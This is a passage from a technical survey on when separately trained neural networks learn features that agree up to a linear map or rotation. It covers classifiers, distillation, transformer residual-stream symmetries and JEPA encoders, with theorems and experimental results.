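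As in linear networks, a further constraint can reduce this ambiguity. For example, among networks with the same predictions, those that minimise the average squared length of f(x) plus the sum of the squared lengths of the output vectors differ only by a rotation, for the same reason that minimum-representation-norm solutions do. Ordinary weight decay is not quite the same penalty, because it acts on the weights that produce f(x) rather than on f(x) itself.

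Another option is to give every feature vector the same length in both networks. The map A must then preserve the length of every f(x), which makes it a rotation if the features point in enough different directions. Two directions are not enough in the plane. For example, the map that keeps (1, 0) fixed and sends (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8) preserves both lengths but not the angle between the vectors. A feature vector in any third direction would rule out this map, because the map would change its length.

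### How well trained networks agree

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* includes a simulation that meets all the assumptions. A teacher with two features assigned inputs to 18 classes, and two students with the teacher's architecture learned to predict those classes. After about 4,000 training steps, a linear map brought the students' features into close agreement.

The same paper compares four released versions of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The correlations between models were much higher at the last hidden layer than at three earlier layers, as one would expect if the predictions constrain only the last one. The theorem does not strictly apply, though, since the four models have different widths and make different predictions. The correlations are also unchanged by any invertible linear map of a model's features, so they can't show whether the models share a geometry.

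### Close predictions can hide unrelated features

Trained networks never give exactly equal probabilities. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages log p(y | x) − log p′(y | x) over inputs and over the teacher's predicted outputs. If a student learns from outputs sampled from its teacher, its cross-entropy loss equals this divergence plus a constant.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small KL divergence between two networks' predictions guarantees almost nothing about their features. In the paper's construction, both networks are very confident in the same answer for each input but arrange the classes differently.

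In a version with five classes, numbered 0 to 4, the first network has two features and places every input of class j on the unit circle at an angle of 72j degrees. The output vector for class j points the same way and has length ρ. The second network is the same except that both angles are 144j degrees. Both networks give the correct class the same high probability, but they rank the other classes differently. For an input of class 0, the first network ranks classes 1 and 4 next, while the second ranks 2 and 3 next.

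| Length ρ | Probability of the correct class | KL divergence | Distance between the logit vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.33 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.022 | 22.4 |
| 20 | 0.999998 | 0.00004 | 44.7 |

If the classes are equally common, the two networks' features are uncorrelated at every ρ, so the best linear map between them explains none of the variance. The KL divergence still falls towards zero because it gives little weight to outputs to which the teacher assigns very low probability. But the proof of linear identifiability uses log-probabilities, which can differ greatly even when the probabilities are tiny.

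In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length of the output vectors grew from 3 to 18. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map connects the features exactly and 0 when they are uncorrelated, never rose above 0.001. So if every training input has just one label, two classifiers can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and still have unrelated features.

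They looked for the same effect in ResNet-18 classifiers with two-dimensional features, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Images of trucks lay between those of automobiles and ships in one run, and between those of automobiles and horses in another. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55, so similar test losses do not imply similar features. This result does not test the theorem itself, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is far from small. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions may also produce more rearrangements than a normal feature layer would.

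On a simpler task with two-dimensional inputs, wider networks learned more similar predictions and features. The theorem concerns the worst case, which training may produce less often as networks grow.

### Close logits guarantee similar features

The last column of the table suggests a better measure, since the logits move apart while the KL divergence shrinks. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, define the logit distance D as the root mean square distance between the two networks' vectors of logits. They first shift each network's output vectors to have mean zero, which doesn't affect the probabilities. Their main bound is

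mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(mμ),

where μ is the m-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the teacher's logits. It measures how much the logits vary along the weakest of the m feature directions. If D² is 1% of mμ, the mean canonical correlation is at least 0.99. As with the approximate Gram-matrix lemma, the error has to be small compared with the teacher's weakest direction. In the five-class example, D² and μ both grow as ρ², so the bound is uninformative at every ρ, as it has to be.

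A small KL divergence does imply a small logit distance if no output is too improbable. When both networks give every output a probability of at least τ, with τ below 1/3,

D² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL divergence.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, and the factor in front of the KL divergence is then about 23 million. The bound therefore guarantees a logit distance of at most 1 only if the KL divergence is below about 0.00000004. Language models give many tokens probabilities far below 1/50,000, which weakens the guarantee further. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

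This matters for distillation, where engineers commonly train a student to minimise the KL divergence from its teacher. Nielsen and colleagues compared such students with others trained to match the teacher's logits by squared or absolute difference. They tested on a synthetic task with seven classes, the 100 image classes of CIFAR-100, and SUB, a set of generated bird images. The SUB teachers learned both the bird's class and an attribute such as the colour of its crest, but the students were trained only on the teachers' class predictions. The researchers then measured how well a linear classifier could predict the attribute from the features.

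| Task | Training target | Class accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL divergence | 0.999 | 0.58 | |
| | squared logit difference | 0.999 | 0.999 | |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 0.480 | 0.515 | |
| | squared logit difference | 0.493 | 0.763 | |
| SUB | KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| | squared logit difference | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
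| | absolute logit difference | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The SUB teachers had a class accuracy of 0.91 and an attribute accuracy of 0.92. Guessing among the 33 attribute values would give 0.03. The KL students therefore classified birds slightly better than their teachers but lost nearly all the linearly readable information about attributes.

The logit students still fell well short of their teachers on attributes, despite a correlation of 0.99. A bound in the same paper may explain why, since its guarantee for an attribute is weaker when reading that attribute depends on feature directions that barely affect the class logits. A bird's crest colour may be one such attribute.

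Ambiguity in the KL target probably doesn't fully explain the gap between the students. On the synthetic task and SUB, the logit students reached a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the KL students, which were trained to minimise it. So the KL students had not reached the minimum of their loss, and some of the gap must come from how training proceeds. The experiments don't cover language models, where the diversity condition is most likely to hold.

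### When the data-generating process is the teacher

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, ask whether a classifier can recover the true factors behind its data, such as an object's position and size. They assume that:

- the factors form a vector z of length 1 with d entries
- each class c has a typical vector vc, also of length 1, and the classes are equally common
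- within a class, z has a probability density proportional to exp(κ vc·z), a symmetric bump on the sphere around vc whose sharpness is κ
- a continuous function turns z into the input x, and no two values of z give the same x
- the differences between the class vectors span all d dimensions, which takes at least d + 1 classes
- the classifier has d features and reaches the global minimum of the cross-entropy loss.

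By Bayes' theorem, the true class probabilities satisfy

log p(c | x) − log p(b | x) = κ(vc − vb)·z.

This model belongs to the same family as before, with f(x) = z and g(c) = κvc. The data-generating process therefore acts as a teacher that a classifier from this family can match exactly. A classifier at the global minimum reproduces the true probabilities, so by linear identifiability its features are Az for some invertible matrix A.

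Reizinger and colleagues also show when A is a rotation. If the classifier's features always have length 1, A maps the sphere to itself and must be a rotation. If only its output vectors have length 1, and there are at least 2d sufficiently varied classes, A is a rotation times a common scale. If neither is constrained to length 1, A can be any invertible linear map. They prove this for a self-supervised method that treats each training example, together with altered copies of it, as its own class. Ordinary classification is the special case in which the labels are the real classes.

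In simulations with 100 classes, a linear map from the classifier's features explained 99.8% of the variance in five true factors, but only 82.1% with 20 factors. With five factors and much tighter classes (κ = 50 instead of 10), the figure fell to 65.5%. Tight classes leave fewer training examples in the regions between them, so the data provide less information about how the factors vary there. The result tolerated some violations of its assumptions better than others: the figure was 99.6% when a normal distribution replaced the assumed one, but 85.4% with a Laplace distribution.

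Reizinger and colleagues also trained image classifiers to recognise only an object's shape, then used a linear map to predict other factors from the features. On Shapes 3D, a collection of rendered scenes, the predicted and true object sizes had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.21 when predicting from the pixels. The theorem cannot explain this result, because with only four shapes in the dataset, a classifier's predictions determine at most three weighted sums of its 512 features. Something about the architecture or the training must have preserved object size, although the task did not require it.

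Nobody knows the true factors for photographs. Linear classifiers on the features of two ImageNet networks predicted most of the human-annotated properties better than chance, but some, such as brightness, were also predictable from untrained networks.

### Rotating a transformer's residual stream

The results above concern only the last hidden layer. The transformers used in modern language models have an exact rotation symmetry that extends through all their layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector h with d entries, called the residual stream. Each layer uses a normalised copy of h to compute an update, which it adds to h. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides h by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain.

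Suppose first that all the gains are 1. A rotation R doesn't change the length of h, so RMSNorm(Rh) = R RMSNorm(h). We can then rotate the whole stream without changing the network's function:

1. Multiply every token embedding, and every position embedding if the model has them, by R, so that the stream starts as Rh.
2. Replace every matrix W that reads from the stream by WRᵀ. These are the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers, the input matrices of the feed-forward layers, and the final readout.
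3. Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream by RW. These are the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward layers.

A reading matrix still produces its old output, because WRᵀR RMSNorm(h) = W RMSNorm(h). Each layer therefore computes its old update u and writes Ru, and the stream becomes Rh + Ru = R(h + u). The same argument applies to the next layer, and the final logits do not change. Every layer must use the same R, because otherwise the update and the stream would be in different coordinates when they are added. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) credit this observation to Ashkboos and colleagues (2024).

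In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) checked the symmetry on a small, randomly initialised transformer. One shared rotation left its predictions essentially unchanged, while a separate random rotation for each matrix changed them significantly.

An invertible map that stretches the residual stream would generally change the model's predictions, because it changes the lengths by which RMSNorm divides. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, note that a common scale factor is the exception, since RMSNorm removes it. Normalisation therefore rules out most stretches of the residual stream, as weight decay does for a linear network's hidden layer, but it does so as an exact property of the architecture.

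### Why learned gains matter

Learned gains interfere with this recipe because rotating before RMSNorm can give a different result from rotating after it. Take h = (1, 1) and gains of 2 and 1. RMSNorm gives (2, 1), which becomes (2.12, −0.71) when rotated clockwise by 45 degrees. If we rotate h first, it becomes (1.41, 0), and RMSNorm then gives (2.83, 0), a vector of a different length.

Let Γ be the diagonal matrix of gains. For the recipe to work, RΓRᵀ must also be diagonal, so that the rotated network can store it as a list of gains. If all the gains differ, the only directions that Γ merely rescales are the coordinate axes, so R must map each axis to an axis. The permitted rotations are therefore the signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. R could still mix coordinates with equal gains, but only if their gains are equal in every normalisation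 layer. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, examined five public language models and found no such pair of coordinates in any of them, although up to 345 coordinates had tied gains within a single layer.

In the first section, the RMSNorm gains Γ seemed to block most rotations of Qwen2.5-0.5B. They do so only while they are kept separate from the matrices that read the normalized vector. Replacing each such matrix W with WΓ and setting the gains to 1 leaves the function unchanged, because W(Γ RMSNorm(h)) = (WΓ)RMSNorm(h). Every rotation is then available.

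LayerNorm, an older normalisation used in GPT-2 and BERT, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. Flipping one coordinate's sign changes this average, so LayerNorm with gains permits only permutations and a sign flip of the whole vector. Sweeney tested the permitted transformations on seven models, and no logit changed by more than 0.00013. Flipping the coordinates' signs independently in GPT-2 changed the logits by as much as 106. Li and Shen describe how to convert LayerNorm into RMSNorm without gains by moving both the gains and the averaging step into the neighbouring matrices. This restores the full set of rotations on the centred stream.

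Other parts of a transformer have different symmetries, as Theus and colleagues and Li and Shen set out:

| Part of the transformer | Changes that preserve the function |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, gains absorbed | rotations and a common scale |
| Residual stream, distinct RMSNorm gains kept | signed permutations and a common scale |
| Queries and keys within an attention head | any invertible linear map, unless position encodings restrict it |
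| Values within an attention head | any invertible linear map |
| Neurons of a feed-forward layer | reordering, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately |

So distances between residual-stream vectors are comparable, up to the common scale, across two copies of a model that differ only by these symmetries, but distances between query vectors are not.

Separately trained models differ by more than exact symmetries, but aligning the symmetries can reveal a close relationship. Theus and colleagues aligned independently trained GPT-2 models with one rotation of the residual stream and a reordering of neurons and attention heads. Loss then stayed low along the straight line between the aligned models' weights. Li and Shen extended this to models with billions of parameters, where loss increased slightly along the line. These results show that the weights are compatible after alignment,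 which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of features. Individual coordinates seem to match much less well. When Sweeney looked for a signed permutation between separately pretrained models such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, the full match failed on new text, and only 0.5% to 3.1% of the coordinates had stable partners.

### What outputs reveal about deeper layers

A language model with RMSNorm meets the earlier fixed-length condition because its last hidden vector always has length √d once the final gains are absorbed into the readout. If two such models have the same width, satisfy the diversity condition and give identical predictions, the linear map between their last hidden layers must preserve these lengths. If the hidden vectors also point in enough different directions, the map is a rotation.

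More information about the outputs cannot remove this rotation, because the readout can undo it. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, concludes that outputs alone can determine the last hidden layer at best up to a rotation.

Matching predictions determine much less about the layers below, because many different networks compute the same f. Khilar illustrates this with a toy network in which a 64-dimensional stream feeds a layer of 32 tanh neurons, but the layer's inputs span only eight dimensions. The first matrix has 2,048 weights, and 1,792 of its degrees of freedom affect only the response to inputs that never occur, so changing them doesn't change the output for any input that does occur. The layer's width is also undetermined, because the layer could contain cancelling neurons like those in the previous section. This doesn't contradict the theorem for tanh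 networks, which assumes that the outputs agree on all inputs and that no neurons are superfluous.

Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem. The rotation symmetry of the residual stream doesn't solve it, because the symmetry implies only that every rotated copy of a transformer computes the same function, not that every transformer computing that function is a rotated copy.

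## When do separately trained encoders agree up to a rotation?

The theorems about classifiers and language models assume that the two models make equal predictions. Many image and text encoders have no shared targets to predict. One may take only photographs as input and another only captions, so there is no common input on which to compare their outputs. If their features still match, the reason must lie in the world that the photographs and captions describe. In this setting, the hidden state of that world is treated as the teacher and the encoders as its students.

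Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that we should expect such a match. Their platonic representation hypothesis is that as networks and datasets grow, learned features converge towards one statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data the networks learn from. They observed that stronger language models agree more with vision models about which examples are similar. The essay *Representational Convergence is not One Thing* sets out their theoretical argument. A contrastive encoder learns to give high inner products to observations that occur together and low ones to the rest. Ideally, the inner product equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between how often two observations occur together and how often they would by chance. If every photograph and every caption corresponded to exactly one state of the world, these ratios would be the same for photographs as for captions,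 and so would the inner products.

That argument covers an idealised contrastive learner. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove a version of the result for another family of encoders and identify what the encoders must have in common.

### Why whitening leaves only rotations

A self-supervised encoder learns from positive pairs, which are related inputs such as two crops of a photograph or two captions of one image. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give the two inputs in a pair similar features. With this goal alone, it could give every input the same features, which would be useless. One way to prevent this is to require whitened features, which have zero mean and identity covariance.

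Whitening also rules out the stretching that separated student B from its teacher. If one encoder has whitened features f(x) and another has features Af(x), the second encoder's features have covariance AAᵀ, which equals the identity exactly when A is a rotation. So if a linear map connects the features of two whitened encoders of equal width, that map is a rotation.

Whitening alone doesn't guarantee a linear map between two encoders, since one could learn an object's colour and the other its size. To guarantee one, the positive pairs also have to determine which quantities the encoders learn.

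### The theorem

Balestriero and LeCun model the world as a finite set of states z with probabilities p(z). Each kind of data, or modality, has a rendering g that turns a state into an input, such as a photograph or a caption. The rendering is injective, meaning different states give different inputs. Positive pairs come from a symmetric distribution π(z, z′) over pairs of states.

An encoder f assigns the features h(z) = f(g(z)) to state z. Because the rendering g is injective, f can produce any function h of the state. The loss depends on the rendering only through h, and otherwise only on π. An image encoder and a text encoder with the same π therefore minimise the same loss over the same functions. If the minimiser is unique up to rotation, their features must agree up to a single rotation. The argument works for any number of modalities.

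The remaining step is to show that the minimiser is unique. For k whitened features, the expected squared distance between the two members of a pair is

2k − 2(c1 + … + ck),

where cj is the correlation of feature j across a pair. The best features are therefore the ones that stay most constant within pairs. They come from the matrix K with entries π(z, z′)/√(p(z)p(z′)), whose eigenvalues are 1 = μ0 ≥ μ1 ≥ μ2 and so on. The first eigenvalue belongs to the constant function, which the zero-mean condition excludes. The smallest possible loss is 2(1 − μ1) + … + 2(1 − μk), and the encoder reaches it exactly when its features span the eigenfunctions of μ1 to μk. If μk is strictly greater than μk+1, only one space of functions does this, and any two whitened bases of it differ by a rotation. This inequality is the spectral-gap condition.

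### A world with four states

Suppose the world contains a dog or a cat, on a beach or in a street, with all four combinations equally likely. The two members of a positive pair show different animals with probability 0.1 and, independently, different settings with probability 0.2.

Every zero-mean function of the state is a weighted sum of three functions: the animal (1 for dog, −1 for cat), the setting (1 for beach, −1 for street) and the product of the two. Their correlations across a pair are 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. An encoder with two features should therefore learn the animal and the setting, which gives a loss of 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2. Learning the product instead of the setting would raise the loss to 1.44.

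| State | Image encoder | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Dog in a street | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Cat on a beach | (−1, 1) | (0, −1.41) |
| Cat in a street | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

Both encoders in the table have a loss of 1.2, and an orthogonal transformation maps one encoder's features to the other's. Each text feature mixes animal and setting, but the distances between states are the same in both encoders.

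If positive pairs never join a dog to a cat, the correlations become 1, 0.6 and 0.6, so the second and third are tied and the gap for two features disappears. One encoder can learn the animal and the setting, while another learns the animal and the product. Compared with the first encoder, the second swaps the two cat states and leaves the dog states unchanged. The inner product between "dog on a beach" and "cat on a beach" is 0 in one encoder and −2 in the other, so no rotation maps one encoder to the other. The encoders can differ this way because the pairs constrain how dogs relate to dogs and cats to cats, but not how the two groups line up.

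### When the pairs differ

Images and captions rarely come with exactly the same pairing. Let K1 and K2 be the matrices for two modalities with the same state probabilities, and let δ be the gap μk − μk+1 of K2. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the root-mean-square distance between the features, after the best rotation, is at most

(2√2/δ) × min(√k ‖K1 − K2‖₂, ‖K1 − K2‖),

where ‖·‖₂ is the largest singular value and ‖·‖ the Frobenius norm. In 300 random small worlds, the actual distance never exceeded 18% of this bound.

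In the four-state world, the two members of a pair differ from each other in both animal and setting with probability 0.02. Suppose that in the text pairs this probability is 0.01 between "dog on a beach" and "cat in a street" and 0.03 between the other two states, with small adjustments to keep the totals at 1. An image encoder with one feature still learns the animal, while the text encoder learns 0.995 times the animal plus 0.099 times the setting. The distance between the two learned features is 0.099, which is below the bound of 0.28.

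With two features, the same change causes no error, although the bound allows one, because the animal and the setting still span the best space. Agreement depends on whether the two sets of pairs select the same space, and a large gap makes that space less sensitive to changes in the pairs. A version of the bound for groups of eigenvectors suggests that directions with large gaps around them should align well, while later directions may not align at all.

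### Finding the rotation

The theorem doesn't give the rotation. Rotating whitened features leaves them whitened, so the means and covariances of unpaired images and captions contain no information about the rotation. But Procrustes alignment can recover it exactly from k matched examples if their features span all k dimensions.

In the four-state world, two matched states are enough to determine the map between the encoders. If "dog on a beach" goes from (1, 1) to (1.41, 0) and "dog in a street" goes from (1, −1) to (0, 1.41), only one linear map is possible. Without any matches, we see only two squares of equally likely points, and eight orthogonal maps turn one into the other. In a less symmetrical world, we can sometimes find the map without any matches, because only one orthogonal map turns one cloud of points into the other.

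### The cost of encoding wording or viewpoint

So far, we have assumed that each state produces one photograph and one caption. In reality, a scene has many captions with different wording and many photographs from different viewpoints. Balestriero and LeCun call such variation "nuisance". It matters for many tasks, but a caption does not determine the camera's viewpoint, so no rotation can match the viewpoint to anything in the text.

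A "good-view" JEPA uses positive pairs that are separate observations of related states, such as two people's captions of the same photograph. A "bad-view" JEPA uses two corruptions of one observation, such as two maskings of a caption. Both maskings tend to preserve the caption's wording, so the encoder can lower its loss by learning the wording.

Suppose each caption in the four-state world is formal or casual, independently of the scene. A bad-view encoder is trained on corruptions that preserve the animal with correlation 0.8, the style with 0.7 and the setting with 0.6. With two features, it learns the animal and the style but not the setting. Its expected squared distance from the image encoder is then 2, compared with 4 for unrelated features. In general, an encoder that uses r of its k features for nuisance has an error of at least 2r, whatever the other encoder learns. If the gap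 condition holds and μk is positive, a good-view encoder uses none for nuisance, because the wording of one caption gives no information about the wording of another.

Bad views can still work with enough data. Two different captions of a scene may have the same words left after masking, which links them indirectly. With denser data, chains of these links can join all descriptions of one scene. But heavy masking may also join different scenes, and more data cannot fix that.

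Next-token prediction has a similar structure, since it matches the start of a document to its continuation, and the two share the author's wording and style. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this is why language models align with vision models only partly and mainly through scale. This argument is heuristic, because the theorem about nuisance assumes a single encoder with whitened features. Without further constraints, next-token prediction determines the features at best up to an invertible linear map (see the previous section).

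### What happened in training

Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders that differed only in their positive pairs, then compared them with image encoders trained separately. For each image–caption pair, they found the ten nearest neighbours by image features and the ten nearest by text features. Their main measure, mutual 10-NN, is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. Rotations don't change this score, but neither do many other maps, so a high score doesn't prove that two encoders differ only by a rotation.

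On Flickr30k, a set of photographs with five captions each, the score was 0.062 for good views, 0.047 for bad views and 0.042 for next-token prediction, where chance was 0.01. Giving next-token prediction two captions of the same image together raised its score only to 0.043, so the second caption helped little without the JEPA objective.

On video clips, where both the image and text pairs could be varied, agreement was 0.067 with good views for both, 0.059 with good text views only, 0.043 with good image views only, and 0.039 with neither. DINOv2, a widely used image encoder trained on crops, agreed more with another image encoder trained on crops than with one trained on different video frames. This supports the idea that agreement depends on whether the two encoders' training pairs match, not just on whether the pairs are good.

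The largest comparison used the 1,024 image–caption pairs from the original work on the platonic hypothesis, with DINOv2 as the image encoder. The first three text encoders below each have 109 million parameters and were trained on texts describing 940 million web images.

| Text encoder | Mutual 10-NN with DINOv2 |
|---|---|
| Good-view JEPA | 0.184 |
| Next-token prediction, same texts | 0.111 |
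| Bad-view JEPA, same texts | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.151 |
| CLIP's text encoder | 0.124 |

The good-view encoder reached 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, about the score that next-token prediction reached after 900 million. However, a fourth run with a stronger regulariser scored only 0.121, which lowers the average over all runs to 0.168.

The comparison with large language models also depends on where the texts came from. For each web image, the encoder received the original description and two captions that another model generated from the image. That model processed images using CLIP, which was trained on image–text pairs. In a smaller experiment with no image captioner, good views scored 0.060, compared with 0.107 when the generated captions were included. The comparison among the three 109-million-parameter encoders is more reliable because they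 were trained on the same texts.

These features are still far from exact rotations of each other. For the 32 leading directions of the Flickr text encoders and DINOv2, the squared error after the best rotation was 33.5 with good views, 39.4 with bad views and 40.3 with next-token prediction. Unrelated features would give 64. In another experiment, the features of an image and its caption had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.3 after rotation.

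A captioning experiment gives more specific evidence for a rotation. Balestriero and LeCun trained a decoder to turn text features into captions, then gave it image features converted by a map fitted on 30,000 Flickr image-text pairs. On new Flickr images, an unrestricted linear map scored 0.531 on CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, and a rotation scored 0.504. On COCO, a different image collection, the rotation scored 0.802, the linear map 0.635 and a small nonlinear network 0.585. The more flexible maps seem to have fitted peculiarities of the Flickr data.

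None of these experiments meets all the theorem's assumptions. Captions omit much of what a photograph shows, so they do not determine the state. DINOv2 learned from crops, which are bad views. The text encoders were trained with LeJEPA, which pushes features towards a standard Gaussian distribution instead of only whitening them. The uniqueness proof doesn't cover this stronger constraint. The theory also doesn't cover encoders of different widths, JEPAs with a learned predictor, or errors from finite data or incomplete training.

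### When the features are the true factors

Two encoders can agree without recovering the factors a person would use to describe the world. Suppose an object drifts at random between two walls at positions 0 and 1. Its most persistent feature is cos(πz), where z is the position. All optimal encoders with one feature would agree on this function up to sign, but it isn't linear in z. A straight line explains 98.6% of the function's variance, so the distortion is mild in this case.

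Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, give conditions under which LeJEPA recovers the true factors. They assume N independent factors with standard Gaussian distributions. The second member of a pair has factors

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is independent Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation within pairs. An unknown nonlinear process turns the factors into the observed data. The theorem is that an encoder with N features reaches the optimum exactly when its features are Qz for some rotation Q.

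The proof resembles the one for finite worlds. Any function of Gaussian factors is a sum of linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree parts, which have correlations ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on across a pair. For ρ = 0.9, the first three are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinear part lowers the total correlation, so the best features are linear, and whitening makes the linear map a rotation.

The exact result requires the factors to be Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues prove that, among worlds with independent factors, additive noise and the same distribution for both members of a pair, the Gaussian is the only distribution for which every optimal whitened encoder is linear in the factors. We can't tell from observations alone whether the true factors are Gaussian. Klindt and colleagues argue that many relevant factors should be roughly Gaussian because they are sums of small influences, but they describe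 this as an argument, not evidence.

The result also holds approximately. Let δ now be the gap between the encoder's loss and the best possible loss for its covariance, ε the Frobenius distance of that covariance from the identity, and D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). Some rotation then brings the features within a mean squared error of

D + (ε + D)²

of the true factors. With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.1 and the bound is about 0.12, summed over all the factors. The denominator is twice ρ − ρ², the spectral gap between linear and quadratic features. If the two members of a pair are almost identical, this gap is small, and a slightly imperfect loss can hide a large nonlinear distortion.

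In simulations with Gaussian factors, a linear map from LeJEPA's features explained more than 99.9% of the factors' variance for up to 2,048 factors. At 4,096 factors, it explained 66% with batches of 256 examples and 99.9% with batches of 1,024.

Recovery was much worse on realistic motion. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated two-joint robot arm. When they drew pairs of joint angles from the Gaussian model, a linear map explained up to 95% of the variance. When the pairs came from a trained controller moving the arm, the joint angles never explained more than 50% of the variance in the features. With frames two steps apart, the encoder's features predicted the first joint with an R² of 0.73 and the second with an R² of 0.01.

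The joints' unequal speeds may explain part of this failure. Their correlations across those frames were 0.999 and 0.996. If the angles were Gaussian, a quadratic function of the first joint's angle would have correlation 0.999² ≈ 0.998, higher than the second joint's 0.996. An encoder that only whitened its features would then do better by encoding the first joint's angle and that quadratic function than by encoding both joints' angles. The controller's angles were also non-Gaussian, and the experiment doesn't separate this cause from the unequal speeds.

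The encoder's width matters too. When there were eight true factors and the encoder had fewer than eight features, it recovered some directions well and lost the others, instead of compressing all eight. Adding features beyond eight did not improve the results further.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

In the terms of Nelson and colleagues, the theorem for finite worlds establishes statistical identifiability, because it shows that separate encoders agree. The LeJEPA theorem also establishes structural identifiability, because it shows that the encoders agree on the true factors. Structural identifiability requires an assumption about the world, just as the teacher had to be balanced for a linear student to match it.

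Nelson and colleagues show the same difference for autoencoders, which compress an input into hidden features and then reconstruct it with a decoder. Suppose two autoencoders produce the same outputs, and each decoder changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Their hidden features then agree up to a rotation and a shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). This square root is 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.014 for 0.01%, so the guarantee is tight only if the decoders almost exactly preserve small distances.

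For the features to match the true factors up to a rotation, the reconstruction must be perfect and the process that turns factors into data must nearly preserve distances. Sliding a white square of fixed size across a black image meets the second condition, because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. If the square can also grow, moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one the same distance, so the process distorts distances.

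### Rotations between trained models

Separately trained models of the same kind often agree approximately up to a rotation. Nelson and colleagues compared two training runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average mismatch, as a fraction of the diameter of the feature space, was 0.219 after the best permutation, 0.150 after the best rotation with a common rescaling, and 0.131 after the best linear map. As with their image classifiers, a general linear map matched the features only slightly better than a rotation with rescaling.

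Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, found a stronger relationship between models that each contain an image encoder and a text encoder. They compared two versions of CLIP trained on different data, and CLIP with SigLIP and FLAVA. After they subtracted the average features, a rotation fitted on images raised the cosine similarity between two models' features of the same image from near zero to about 0.8–0.9. The same rotation also greatly improved the match between the models' text features, although it was fitted without any text.

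This isn't obvious in advance, because images and texts occupy separate regions of each model's feature space. Gupta and colleagues explain it through the inner products between images and texts. Suppose two models of equal width, with image features f and f′ and text features g and g′, satisfy

f(x)·g(y) = f′(x)·g′(y)

for every image x and text y. If the features span the space, the argument from the previous section applies: f′ = Af for some invertible matrix A, which must be a rotation because both models give every feature vector length 1, provided that the images point in enough different directions. To keep the inner products equal, the texts must satisfy g′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹g, which is Ag when A is a rotation. One rotation therefore maps both images and texts.

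The proof can require many images, because a symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. For 512 features that span their full space, it requires 131,328 suitable images. In practice, images from 10 to 15 breeds of cats and dogs were enough to align the remaining breeds well for classification. More flexible maps fitted the images more closely but transferred badly to text, much like those in the captioning experiment.

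All of these models learned from matched images and captions, so their success doesn't show that separate image-only and text-only encoders would agree equally well. Gokmen, Klusty and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to that one in *DuoJEPA*. They trained one encoder on optical satellite images and another on radar images of the same places. They then fitted a rotation on 8,000 matched pairs and used it to look for each image's partner among 4,000 candidates.

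| Training | Map | Partner in top ten, optical to radar | Partner in top ten, radar to optical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | rotation | 7.1% | 11.4% |
| Separate | linear | 31.7% | 27.8% |
| Joint | rotation | 70.4% | 69.5% |

Chance is 0.25%, so the separately trained encoders shared some structure, but a rotation captured much less of it than a linear map did. In joint training, an extra layer learned to translate each encoder's features into the other's, which made the two feature spaces nearly rotations of each other.

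The result doesn't contradict the theorem by Balestriero and LeCun, because the satellite encoders learned from crops of single images, which are bad views. Another reason not to expect a rotation is that LeJEPA applies its Gaussian constraint to the output of a small network placed after the encoder, while Gokmen and colleagues compared the encoders' own features, which nothing forced to be white. Scaling each feature to unit variance raised the rotation's success rates to 17.6% and 20.6%. The evidence comes from a single control run, which also used a different regularisation strength. Nobody has yet tested whether separate satellite encoders with good views would do better.

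### Does the agreement extend to fine details?

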